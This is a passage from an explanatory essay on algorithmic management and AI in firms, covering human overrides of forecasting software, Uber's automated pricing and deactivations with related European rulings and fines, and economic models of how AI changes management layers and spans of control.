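Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers at different times across 131 locations. With the test, new hires stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. The researchers checked output per hour in some of the firms and thought it unlikely that these managers were accepting shorter service in return for more productive workers. They concluded that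 managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. The comparison was not randomised, though, so managers who overrule the test may also be worse at training staff or persuading them to stay.

A car-parts retailer ran a field experiment on letting its merchants override the software that guides its stocking decisions. Overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on mature and declining ones. The likely reason is that the software has little sales data on new parts. If a car model came out two years ago, few of its parts have failed yet, and a merchant who talks to garages may know which ones will. If a brake pad has ten years of sales, she knows little about it that isn't in the data. The retailer could keep most of the benefit of overrides by allowing them only on growing products.

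A company can also let people correct a forecast's inputs instead of its output. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) tested this at a spare-parts chain in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. The distinction would have mattered at Zillow, where staff discussed early in 2021 whether to raise the model's assumed rate of price growth. A corrected growth rate can come down again as new sales data arrive, whereas an automatic increase on every offer stays until somebody removes it.

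Managers do best where the software leaves out a cost. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* describes supermarket managers who improved on an automatic ordering system, partly by moving orders from busy days to quiet ones. The system didn't account for the labour of handling deliveries. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes, and it outperformed the managers. So a manager's advantage over the software can be temporary if the company uses her overrides to improve it.

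### Business advice in Kenya

Each of these programs did one narrow job, but an AI system that advises on a whole business leaves the user much more to judge. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and gave a random group of them a business assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

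The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. The assistant made entrepreneurs who had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were equal in size, those figures would average to a gain of about 2.5%, which a trial this small could easily miss. The groups differed in which advice they followed, but apparently not in the questions they asked or the advice they received.

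This is a warning for companies that, like Block, want to give every employee an AI adviser in place of a manager. Weaker employees may follow the wrong suggestions, and they would benefit most from a manager who can tell good advice from bad. GPT-4 is several generations old, and better models should give less bad advice. But advice that is good in general can be wrong for a particular shop, so the user's judgment would still matter.

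CEO-Bench tested newer models on decisions closer to a chief executive's. Customers and competitors kept changing, and more than half of the simulated companies went bankrupt.

### Conditions for handing over allocation

Software allocates money well when it makes many similar decisions, gets quick feedback, works in a stable environment and doesn't deal with anyone who profits from its errors. Ordering mature car parts comes close to meeting all four conditions. Zillow met only the first, and making many similar decisions helped it less than it might seem.

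Buying many houses averages out errors that are peculiar to one house, such as a damp wall nobody noticed. It does nothing about an error that affects every house at once, such as a missed slowdown. If the typical size of the first kind of error is σ and of the second is τ, the typical error in the average price of n houses is

√(σ²/n + τ²)

If the error specific to each house (σ) is 5% and the error shared by all houses (τ) is 4%, the typical error is 6.4% for one house and 4.0% for the average of 10,000. Buying only standard houses that are easy to value, as Seru recommends, would reduce σ but not τ. Barton wanted to buy many houses to spread the business's costs, but doing so also put more money at risk from the shared error.

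Slow feedback made this worse, because Zillow bought 9,680 houses in three months but needed three to six months to learn what they would sell for. If it had bought only as many houses as it sold, it would have bought 3,032 that quarter and grown more slowly.

The accounting-and-payroll firm's three core decisions meet the conditions unevenly.

| Decision | Many similar decisions? | Quick feedback? | Stable environment? | Does anyone profit from errors? |
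|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting $10 million between two products | No, one split a year | Partly, since sales respond over months | Fairly, for established products | Yes, the head of the product that gets too much |
| Entering Brazil | No | No, it may take years | No, local rivals will respond | Yes, for example a local company that sells itself to the firm at too high a price |
| Ordering the roadmap | Partly, since there are many features but they differ | Yes for features the firm releases, never for those it rejects | Partly, since rivals copy features | Yes, teams that want their own features built |

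The last column shows that the counterparty can be someone inside the company. People selling houses to Zillow knew more about them than its software did, and a product head knows more about her product than the system that sets her budget. She can leave a poor forecast uncorrected if it works in her favor, just as a homeowner can accept an offer that is too high.

The firm can still hand over parts of these decisions. Once people have given payroll $4 million, software could divide payroll's advertising money among 200 campaigns every week and learn from sales figures within days. The Brazil decision doesn't repeat like this, so the system should only advise on it. The roadmap falls in between. The car-parts experiment suggests that software could rank fixes to features customers have used for years, and that product managers could overrule it on new features, where it has little data.

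## Uber: software in the place of a line manager

Zillow's software priced houses, but people still managed the staff who bought them. At Uber, the ride-hailing company, software sets the price of each trip and the driver's pay, chooses the driver and scores the work. For several years it also blocked drivers' accounts with no person involved. Researchers call this algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, price, evaluate or discipline work. Few companies have taken it further than Uber, which has 100,000 drivers in the United Kingdom alone, according to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025).

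### From the trip request to the blocked account

When a passenger asks for a car, the software chooses a driver, as a dispatcher with a radio once did. Uber uses "batched matching", which pairs a group of waiting passengers with a group of nearby drivers. Suppose one driver is a minute from Ana and two minutes from Ben, while a second driver is three minutes from Ana and ten from Ben. If the first driver goes to Ana and the second to Ben, the passengers' combined wait is eleven minutes. Sending the first driver to Ben and the second to Ana cuts it to five. A human dispatcher could work this out for two cars but not for thousands.

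Drivers may decline an offer, but in a workshop that Binns and colleagues held with 15 drivers, some suspected that the software sends fewer trips to those who decline often. One called it "indirectly forcing the driver to accept". The trip data are inconclusive. Drivers whose hourly pay held up under Uber's new pricing tended to accept only slightly more trips.

Uber's pricing software does the part of a manager's job that concerns pay and incentives. A manager who is short of staff on a Friday night might offer overtime, whereas the software can offer more for the trip. Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. The software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, based on the place, the time,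 the chance that either side will cancel and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was working towards "the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

Passenger ratings take the place of a manager who watches drivers work. Passengers score each trip out of five stars, and the software averages the scores. If one passenger in ten gives a driver one star and the rest give five, the average is 4.6. No supervisor sees whether the low scores came from a rude driver or a traffic jam.

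Blocking a driver's account, which Uber calls deactivation, serves as suspension or dismissal. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber suspended drivers when its systems flagged them as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete.

| Step | Manager's job it replaces | What the software does | What people at headquarters decide |
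|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | Assigning work | Picks a driver for each request | What the matching should aim for, such as short waits for passengers |
| Pricing | Setting pay and getting staff to work at busy times | Sets each fare and each driver's pay | How pay works, and what Uber should earn overall |
| Ratings | Observing and appraising work | Averages passengers' scores | What score is too low |
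| Deactivation | Discipline and dismissal | Flags drivers, and in some past cases blocked them | What counts as fraud, and which cases a person reviews |

The software makes none of the decisions in the last column, which include core decisions. It makes an enormous number of decisions, but they are routine.

### A flat hierarchy with central control

A company with 100,000 workers needs about 14,300 managers across all levels if each manager has 8 direct reports, and about 6,700 if each has 16. These figures only give an idea of how much managing Uber's software does. Uber didn't abolish that many jobs, because taxi firms never employed a manager for every eight drivers and many taxi drivers worked for themselves.

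Drivers therefore have hardly any hierarchy above them, but they didn't gain the authority that managers would have had. People at Uber changed the whole workforce's pay in a single decision when they replaced the fixed commission with dynamic pricing. One driver told Binns and colleagues that drivers had agreed to it "because we do not have any other option".

Uber also gives drivers much less information than Block promises its staff through the company world model. Uber removed the passenger's fare from drivers' weekly earnings reports when it introduced dynamic pricing, and it bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Since around the end of 2024, it has shown drivers its average cut for each week, but not its cut on each trip. Both companies have tried to do without line managers, so an outsider can learn little from a flat organization chart about how much the people at the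 bottom know or control.

The software does some of a manager's four jobs better than others. It carries information well and motivates drivers through pay, though crudely. Drivers complain most about how it handles exceptions and settles conflicts. One driver who challenged Uber about its cut recalled being told that a driver who saw the price and took the trip had accepted the price. A line manager might have given the same answer, but could also have passed the complaint upwards.

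Uber's software doesn't set shifts. Drivers choose when to log in and may work for rival apps, and Uber argues that this makes them entrepreneurs rather than managed staff. Courts have disagreed about drivers' legal status. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2021 that Uber's drivers are workers with rights such as the minimum wage. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected a trade union's claim that Uber drivers in general are employees, according to *Uber ruling*, a summary by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. The court gave weight to signs of entrepreneurship such as several sources of income and the freedom to use other platforms, according to Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). A driver's legal status thus depends on more than how closely the software directs each trip.

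### Fuller cars, then longer waits

Early evidence suggested that Uber's system used drivers' time better than taxi firms did. In 2016 the economists Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger compared UberX, Uber's standard service, with taxis in several American cities. UberX drivers had a passenger in the car for about a 30% larger share of their working time than taxi drivers did, and for about a 50% larger share of their miles. Cramer and Krueger attributed the difference partly to the matching technology, but also to Uber's larger scale, its flexible supply of drivers and inefficient taxi regulation.

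If a taxi carries passengers for 40% of a shift, a 30% improvement raises this to 52%. Fares per minute could then fall by 23% and the driver would still take in the same amount per hour. How passengers, drivers and the company share the gain depends on prices, and people at headquarters decide how the software sets them.

Binns and colleagues studied how drivers fared later. With Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data, they used drivers' legal right to a copy of their personal data to collect records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024. They calculated hourly pay in two ways, one counting all the time a driver is logged in and available, as UK employment judges do, and the other counting only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one, as Uber does.

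| Hours counted | Average hourly pay, year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

These figures are adjusted for inflation but don't subtract the driver's fuel, insurance and repairs. Dividing the first row by the second gives the share of logged-in time that Uber counted as work. It fell from about 60% before the change to 53% after it, or from about 36 paid minutes per hour to 32. Most of the 14% fall therefore came from waiting longer, and only a little from lower pay while working.

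Uber doesn't pay drivers for waiting time, so extra drivers cost it very little and shorten the wait for passengers. As one driver in the workshop said, "They have no cost, but we have cost". A taxi firm that paid hourly wages would have a reason to send surplus drivers home. Uber's software may match cars and passengers very well and still leave drivers idle if its objective doesn't penalize idle time. The researchers think a transport service with this much data could instead predict demand and offer drivers set hours.

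Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts beforehand, and the researchers found no clear difference in their hours or experience.

The study can't establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period, and drivers in the workshop complained of a large influx of new drivers. The 258 drivers had also signed up with a campaigning organisation, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers.

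To test whether drivers' experience was still useful, the researchers also trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance and time of day, and used them to predict pay in later years. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and a score below 0 means that guessing the average would have worked better. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, the year dynamic pricing arrived. A drop that large is hard to trust, because a model trained on 2017 still scored 0.79 on 2023. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so pay had become predictable again, and drivers could presumably relearn its patterns too.

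### Uber's share of the fare

Drivers suspected that Uber was keeping more than its old 25% share of fares. After reports of cuts as high as 47%, an Uber spokesman said that such figures were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for many years. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's mean share was indeed still 25%, but the median had risen to 29%. Uber took more than half of some fares and lost money on others.

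Uber's average percentage per trip can stay the same while its share of total fares rises, because it now takes a bigger percentage of expensive trips. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber has kept £17 out of £50, or 34%. Under a fixed commission, a driver's earnings rose in proportion to the fare. The researchers found that drivers now earn less per minute on trips where Uber's share is higher.

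They estimate that what Uber keeps per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 in the two years to February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. If these figures aren't adjusted for inflation, it explains a good part of the rise, since British consumer prices went up by about a fifth between the two periods. Uber's own figure for its share is lower because it subtracts passengers' discounts and outside fees such as London's congestion charge.

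Some critics object to individual pricing itself. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) describes companies using detailed data on workers to set hourly pay that is personal, variable and hard to predict, much as shops might charge each customer a different price. The TUC (2026), the British trade union federation, reports that two workers doing the same task may receive entirely different amounts. Binns and colleagues did not test whether Uber would offer two drivers different pay for the same trip. But the concern is reasonable, because Uber's chief executive told investors that the company had moved from flat rates to estimates for each trip "based on the driver".

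A human manager can also pay favourites more, but software can do it on a larger scale, and outsiders find it harder to notice. Uber's staff can see the whole pattern, while drivers had to pool nine years of records to find part of it.

### Algorithmic management in ordinary firms

Algorithmic management has spread well beyond apps. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) presents an OECD survey of employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. More than 6,000 mid-level managers took part, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. About 90% of the American firms and 79% of the European ones use algorithmic management tools, according to New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work*.

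The survey covered 15 tasks for instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers, so these percentages don't mean that nine in ten American firms are run like Uber. The tasks include setting work schedules and tracking working time, which software did in many offices long before anyone called it AI. Others are closer to Uber's practices, such as assigning clients to workers, tracking workers' location and sanctioning poor performance. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* reports that tools for evaluating workers are very common only in the United States.

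The survey respondents were middle managers, so in these firms the tools mostly work alongside managers. They thought the software often improved their decisions and made their jobs more satisfying. They also worried that it was unclear who was accountable, that the software's logic was hard to follow, and that the tools did too little to protect workers' health. The survey can't show whether decisions improved, and the workers managed with these tools might have answered differently. Still, managers who benefit from the tools had no obvious reason to invent the worry about accountability.

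Accountability is harder to trace in such a firm than at a company with one boss. If software ranks a warehouse team and the team's manager dismisses the lowest-ranked worker, the manager can blame the ranking, the software's supplier can blame the manager, and the executive who bought the software may never have heard of the case.

### The symbolic human

European law already restricts fully automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person must still be able to ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

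A company can try to avoid Article 22 by having a person review decisions. Several drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it blocked their accounts for alleged fraud and refused to give them the data behind the decision. Uber argued that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to *April 2023*, a summary by WageIndicator, a foundation that tracks labour law.

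A lower court had accepted Uber's human review, but the appeal judges overturned its ruling on this point, according to Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers in London. One reason was that nobody at Uber had contacted the drivers in person or heard their side. Another was that Uber couldn't give an example of the risk team speaking to a driver after the first warning and block, then deciding the case on the basis of that conversation. The judges also found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

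In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the team in Kraków held formal authority over dismissals while the software held real authority. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require a genuine reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The court's reasoning suggests that the reviewer should also have a source of facts besides the software, most obviously the driver.

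Real review costs much more than symbolic review. If software flags 1,000 accounts a week and a reviewer spends 40 minutes on each, reading the trip records and phoning the driver, the company needs about 19 full-time reviewers. At five minutes each, it needs two or three. But five-minute reviews remove few of the software's errors, and there can be many. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drivers are cheating, and the software catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the honest drivers. It flags 99 honest drivers, so more than half of the flagged drivers have done nothing wrong.

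The court decided two linked cases the same day. One concerned Uber's matching, pricing and ratings. The other concerned the "fraud probability score", earnings profiles and trip allocation used by Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, according to WageIndicator. The judges also treated several of these processes as automated decisions, so Article 22 applies well beyond dismissal. They largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the algorithms (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*) and did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold what was needed to explain a decision.

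The rulings gave drivers a right to information but did not give them their jobs back, and Uber was slow to provide the information. In October 2023, a lower court in Amsterdam found that Uber had still not properly explained the dismissal of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case.

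### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for decisions it had left entirely to software. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It found that no human was involved when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or when it blocked them temporarily or permanently for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority, CNIL. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million and €290 million over drivers' data.

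Uber disputes much of this and has appealed, but no court has yet ruled. It told Sterling that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that drivers could challenge them, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, because in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. That number leaves out temporary fraud suspensions, which may have affected many more people. Drivers who rely on the app lose that income during even a short suspension. The European Data Protection Board states that Uber has since stopped the violations, so the decision describes how Uber used to work.

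In a new lawsuit, the Dutch foundation WIE International is asking a court in Amsterdam to stop Uber from using its automated system to set pay and allocate trips, and to make it compensate drivers in seven countries, including the UK. The claim could run into billions of euros, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. WIE International's summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, cites estimates by the economic consultancy Oxera that 66.7% of the UK drivers in its data lost an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48% lost income. The foundation commissioned these estimates, and Oxera describes them as preliminary.

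If the court agrees, Uber could not comply by adding human reviewers. Suppose 100,000 drivers receive ten offers a day each. A reviewer who spent one minute on each offer would get through 480 in an eight-hour day, so Uber would need more than 2,000 reviewers a day, and a minute is hardly enough for real review. Uber would more likely have to return to a published tariff or persuade the court that automated pricing is necessary for its contract with drivers. Human review suits rare, serious decisions such as dismissal, but when decisions are small and frequent, people can exercise real control only over the rule that produces them.

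### New rules on automated management

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, combines both kinds of control. Platforms must tell workers about their automated systems and regularly evaluate how those systems affect them. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, and workers may ask for a review of significant decisions and contest them. These protections also cover self-employed people, which matters now that the Dutch court has declined to treat Uber's drivers as employees. The directive also requires countries to presume that platform workers are employees where there are signs that the platform controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise.

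But a directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and all but four of the 27 member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for passing theirs, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by the day before (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The fourth is apparently Lithuania, judging by the countries tagged in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About half of the other countries were debating bills. Some 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and until their own country acts, most of them must rely on the GDPR, which applies directly.

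The EU's AI Act will add duties for employers in general. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they recruit people, allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour, monitor workers or help decide on dismissals. A company using one must tell its workers and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

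In the United States, states have taken the lead in regulating automated management. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, saying its restrictions were too broad. Luna's dismissal of a shop worker in San Francisco might have been lawful even under that bill, because people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-75 requires ride-hailing platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it, as Binns and colleagues note.

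## What economic models predict for layers and spans of control

Most recent models of AI and management start from the idea that managers exist to solve the problems their staff can't. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) turned this idea into a theory of the firm. Uber's drivers rarely need anyone to tell them how to do their job, so economists who study hierarchies would expect a company like Uber to have few managers per worker.

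### A hierarchy of problem-solvers

Knowledge takes time to acquire, and nobody can tell in advance who will be able to solve a given problem. Teaching every worker the rare cases would be wasteful, so in Garicano's model workers learn the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who spend their time on exceptions.

Suppose the accounting-and-payroll firm has consultants who each set up one customer's payroll a week. Let z be the share of set-ups that a consultant finishes without help, and h the share of a manager's week that each question takes. A manager with n consultants gets n(1 − z) questions a week, so her week is full when

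h × n × (1 − z) = 1, which gives n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

If z is 0.5 and h is 0.1, or half a day, she can support 20 consultants, who bring her ten questions. An AI assistant that answers the most common questions might raise z to 0.8, which would let her support 50. But the questions that still reach her are unusual, and if each takes two days (h = 0.4), she can support only 12.5 consultants, fewer than before she had the AI. Her span stays at 20 if each remaining question takes a day and a quarter. AI can therefore widen or narrow spans, depending on whether the number of questions per consultant falls by a larger factor than the time per question rises.

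AI could also remove a whole layer. With 1,000 consultants and z at 0.5, 500 questions a week go to 50 first-line managers. Suppose these managers can answer 400 and pass the 100 hard ones to 10 senior specialists. An AI that knew everything the first-line managers know could answer the 400, so the firm could keep the specialists and do without the first-line managers. Block's plan makes sense on this reasoning. The saving would be smaller if the first-line managers had also prepared the hard cases, for example by collecting the customer's records. If each hard question then took a specialist two days instead of half a day, the firm would need 40 specialists, who are the hardest people to hire.

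The firm also chooses how much its workers know. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of this research, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) quote the economist Harold Demsetz: "direction substitutes for education". When chat and email make questions quicker to answer, a firm can hire people who know less and let them ask. If h halves to 0.05 and z stays at 0.5, the manager's span doubles from 20 to 40. If the firm also switches to cheaper consultants who finish only 20% of set-ups alone (z = 0.2), the span rises only to 25.

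### AI that works alone and AI that only assists

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to this model. People differ in the share of problems they can solve, and each firm has at most two layers (workers and the "solvers" who help them). Every copy of the AI has the same fixed knowledge. An autonomous AI can do the work itself or advise, but a non-autonomous one can only advise.

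Who gains depends on the kind of AI. Suppose people's knowledge is spread evenly, from those who can solve no problems alone to those who can solve all of them, and each question takes half of a solver's time. Before AI, about 76% of people are workers and 24% are solvers. If the AI can solve 42.5% of problems, the model gives these earnings, where 1 is the value of one solved problem.

| Person | No AI | AI that only assists | AI that can also work alone |
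|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Most knowledgeable | 1.58 | 1.56 | 2.00 |

An AI that only assists gives the least knowledgeable people cheap help, while an AI that can work alone competes with them for routine work. The best problem solvers then stop helping them and supervise AI agents instead. Because the economy produces more with autonomous AI, a rule that limited AI to giving advice would reduce inequality but also lower total output.

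AI narrows some spans of control and widens others. Before AI, the most knowledgeable solver helps 8.5 workers, who can solve 76% of problems themselves. Afterwards she helps 3.5 AI agents, which need her more often because they can solve only 42.5%. She still earns more than before, because each agent costs about half as much as one of those workers. The least knowledgeable of the original solvers used to help two people who could solve almost no problems, and he now supervises 3.5 agents. If the AI could solve 85% of problems, a solver could supervise 13 agents, and some human solvers would move to routine work because the AI could answer the questions they used to answer.

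The evidence on AI that only assists is mixed. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of a customer support centre where an AI assistant helped less skilled agents much more than experienced ones, but in the Kenyan trial the assistant made the weaker entrepreneurs do worse. A support agent soon learns whether an answer has fixed the customer's problem, while a shopkeeper may follow bad advice for months. In the model, advice either solves the problem or visibly fails to, which is closer to the support centre than to the Kenyan trial.

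Firms in the main model have at most two layers, so it can't show whether middle managers would disappear, although Ide and Talamàs report that many of their results hold with more layers. They also assume there is more work than people and AI together can do, so nobody is unemployed. Without this assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, but a hierarchy remains because the most knowledgeable people still handle the problems the AI can't solve.

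### The cost of checking

An AI's wrong answers often look like right ones, and someone has to catch them. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) added this checking to the theory. In its model, junior workers do tasks and ask senior experts for help. The firm decides how knowledgeable its workers should be, and pays more for greater knowledge.

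In one version, the AI does the easiest tasks and workers check all its output. Suppose a task takes a worker an hour, checking the AI's version takes 24 minutes, and redoing a faulty one takes 48 minutes. Suppose also that the AI gets one task in five wrong and an expert spends half an hour on each question. At the wages Xu and colleagues use in their illustrations, a firm that had 100 workers before AI would change as follows.

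| Share of tasks the AI does | Workers | Experts | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 30 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 82 | 25 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 74 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 65 | 10 | 6.5 |

At first the AI mostly reduces the number of workers, so each expert has slightly fewer people to help. Later the firm hires workers who know more, partly because they must understand the tasks they check. These workers ask fewer questions, so the firm needs far fewer experts. The number of experts falls throughout, even while each one helps fewer workers, so a narrower span of control doesn't have to mean more managers.

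In this version of Xu and colleagues' model, spans narrow before widening only if workers could solve less than half of the problems themselves before AI. Otherwise, spans widen from the start, although Xu and colleagues describe narrowing and then widening as a general pattern.

The hierarchy can also collapse to a single layer. Suppose a question takes an expert 48 minutes and checking takes 30 minutes. If the AI made no errors, the firm would drop its separate layer of experts once the AI could do 70% of tasks. At a 5% error rate the threshold rises to 76%, and at error rates above about 19% the collapse never happens. The resulting firm is flat because all its staff are experts. About 65 people who can solve any problem replace 100 workers and 28 experts.

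In another version, closer to Block's plan, workers with a question ask the AI first, and human experts check its answers and handle whatever it can't answer. Because questions now take less expert time on average, the firm hires workers who know less and ask more questions. Suppose an expert needs 48 minutes to answer a question in person and 18 to check an AI answer, and one AI answer in ten is wrong. Before AI, workers solve 65% of problems themselves and each expert supports 3.6 workers. When the AI becomes just good enough to be worth adopting, the firm switches to workers who solve only 31%, and the span drops to 2.1 workers per expert. It returns to 3.6 only when the AI can answer all but the hardest 4% of problems.

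Xu and colleagues conclude that firms shouldn't flatten their hierarchies in anticipation of better AI, because they may run short of people to handle exceptions and check quality. Block took that risk when it cut its staff before its new system was ready. But the conclusion depends on experts checking every AI answer. A firm that checked one answer in ten would save most of the checking time and let some errors through. The model excludes this option by assuming that errors cost far more than the task is worth, which is plausible for a tax filing but not for a question about where to find a file.

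### Decisions that AI cannot shorten

A manager may also have to spend time on decisions that AI can't make any quicker. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, gives the example of a newsroom. AI can write the short everyday items, but publishing a disputed story remains the editor's call. Farach, who works at Microsoft, divides the share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes into a routine part, which shrinks as the company acquires more AI, and a fixed floor, f. The span can then approach but never exceed

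1 / f

In one illustration, each subordinate takes 30% of a manager's time before AI, and AI can reduce this to no less than 6%. The manager's span of control starts at 3.3 subordinates, rises to 12 with ten units of AI, and can never pass 16.7. Without the 6% floor, it would reach 37 with ten units and 337 with a hundred. In a company with 4,096 front-line workers, the floor keeps the number of layers from falling below three, down from seven before AI.

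For Jack Dorsey to have his ideal of 6,000 direct reports, the minimum time he must spend on each could be at most 1/6,000 of his total, or 24 seconds in a 40-hour week. He could manage that only if someone else or the AI made almost every consequential decision about their work.

Farach states that the size of the floor is an assumption. A benchmark by Pan and colleagues, which he cites, is weak evidence that a floor exists. AI models had to choose between ways of continuing a software or research task. They chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already in the record, but only 21.0% of the time when finding it would take much more work. The benchmark measures the models' judgment, not managers' time. Training also improved the models' scores, so any floor could fall.

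The limit on a manager's span also depends on whether a task takes time per subordinate or per manager. If a manager needs five hours a week for a budget whatever the size of her team, she has less time for her staff, but a better AI can still widen her span without limit. Only work that takes more time for each extra person, such as deciding whether to dismiss someone, creates a ceiling. A core decision such as whether to enter Brazil can therefore take up much of a chief executive's week without putting a ceiling on how many people report to her.

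### Models that predict flatter firms

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* models a company that gives each task to whichever person or AI agent costs least, after adding a penalty for risk. Each extra layer of management is expensive because it widens the pay gap between every layer and the next. If that gap is 5% multiplied by the number of layers, the chief executive of a firm with four layers earns about twice as much as a front-line worker, while the chief executive of a firm with six layers earns almost five times as much.

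If a company can redesign its hierarchy, it never has more layers with AI than without it, provided that a "layer-redundancy" condition holds. Under this condition, any hierarchy deeper than the best all-human one could lose a layer without raising costs. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since executives want to know whether they can remove a layer without raising costs. The prediction of wider spans follows arithmetically, because a firm with the same number of front-line workers and fewer layers must have more reports per manager.

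*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that a firm may shrink to one director who instructs many AI agents, with experts who check the agents' output and take on liability for errors. Middle managers and coordinators would be replaced first, because software can easily record and copy what they do. The experts could be replaced too, since every correction they make is training data for an AI that could do their job. The firm would then still need someone to bear the liability.

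### Motivation, conflict and liability

The models mainly cover one of a hierarchy's four jobs, handling exceptions. They include some of the cost of carrying information, but very little about motivating people or settling conflicts with someone accountable for the decision.

Workers in these models use everything they know and never lose interest or resign. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg contrast their approach with an older line of research in which managers exist to monitor their subordinates. In that theory, software that tracks workers widens a manager's span, as at Uber, even if it can't answer their questions. If her job is to persuade good people to stay, software that tracks workers or answers their questions doesn't help her much. Xu and colleagues list workers' resistance to the technology and complacency about its output as subjects for later research.

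The knowledge models leave out conflict because every problem in them has a right answer that a more knowledgeable person can supply. The accounting and payroll heads' dispute over the $10 million has no such answer, so a manager settles it with her authority rather than superior knowledge. An AI that raised z to 0.99 would not bring the two heads closer to agreement, and many core decisions involve disputes like this.

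The models treat liability only as a cost. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* adds the risk of legal trouble and lost reputation to the cost of using AI, but doesn't cover how companies divide decision rights and accountability between people and AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* more realistically assigns liability to particular people, but a company can't always choose who is liable. A court may hold the director responsible even if an expert has agreed to accept liability. Farach notes that the need for accountability could help explain a floor, but his model doesn't separate it from the need for good judgment.

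### A test: review time per subordinate

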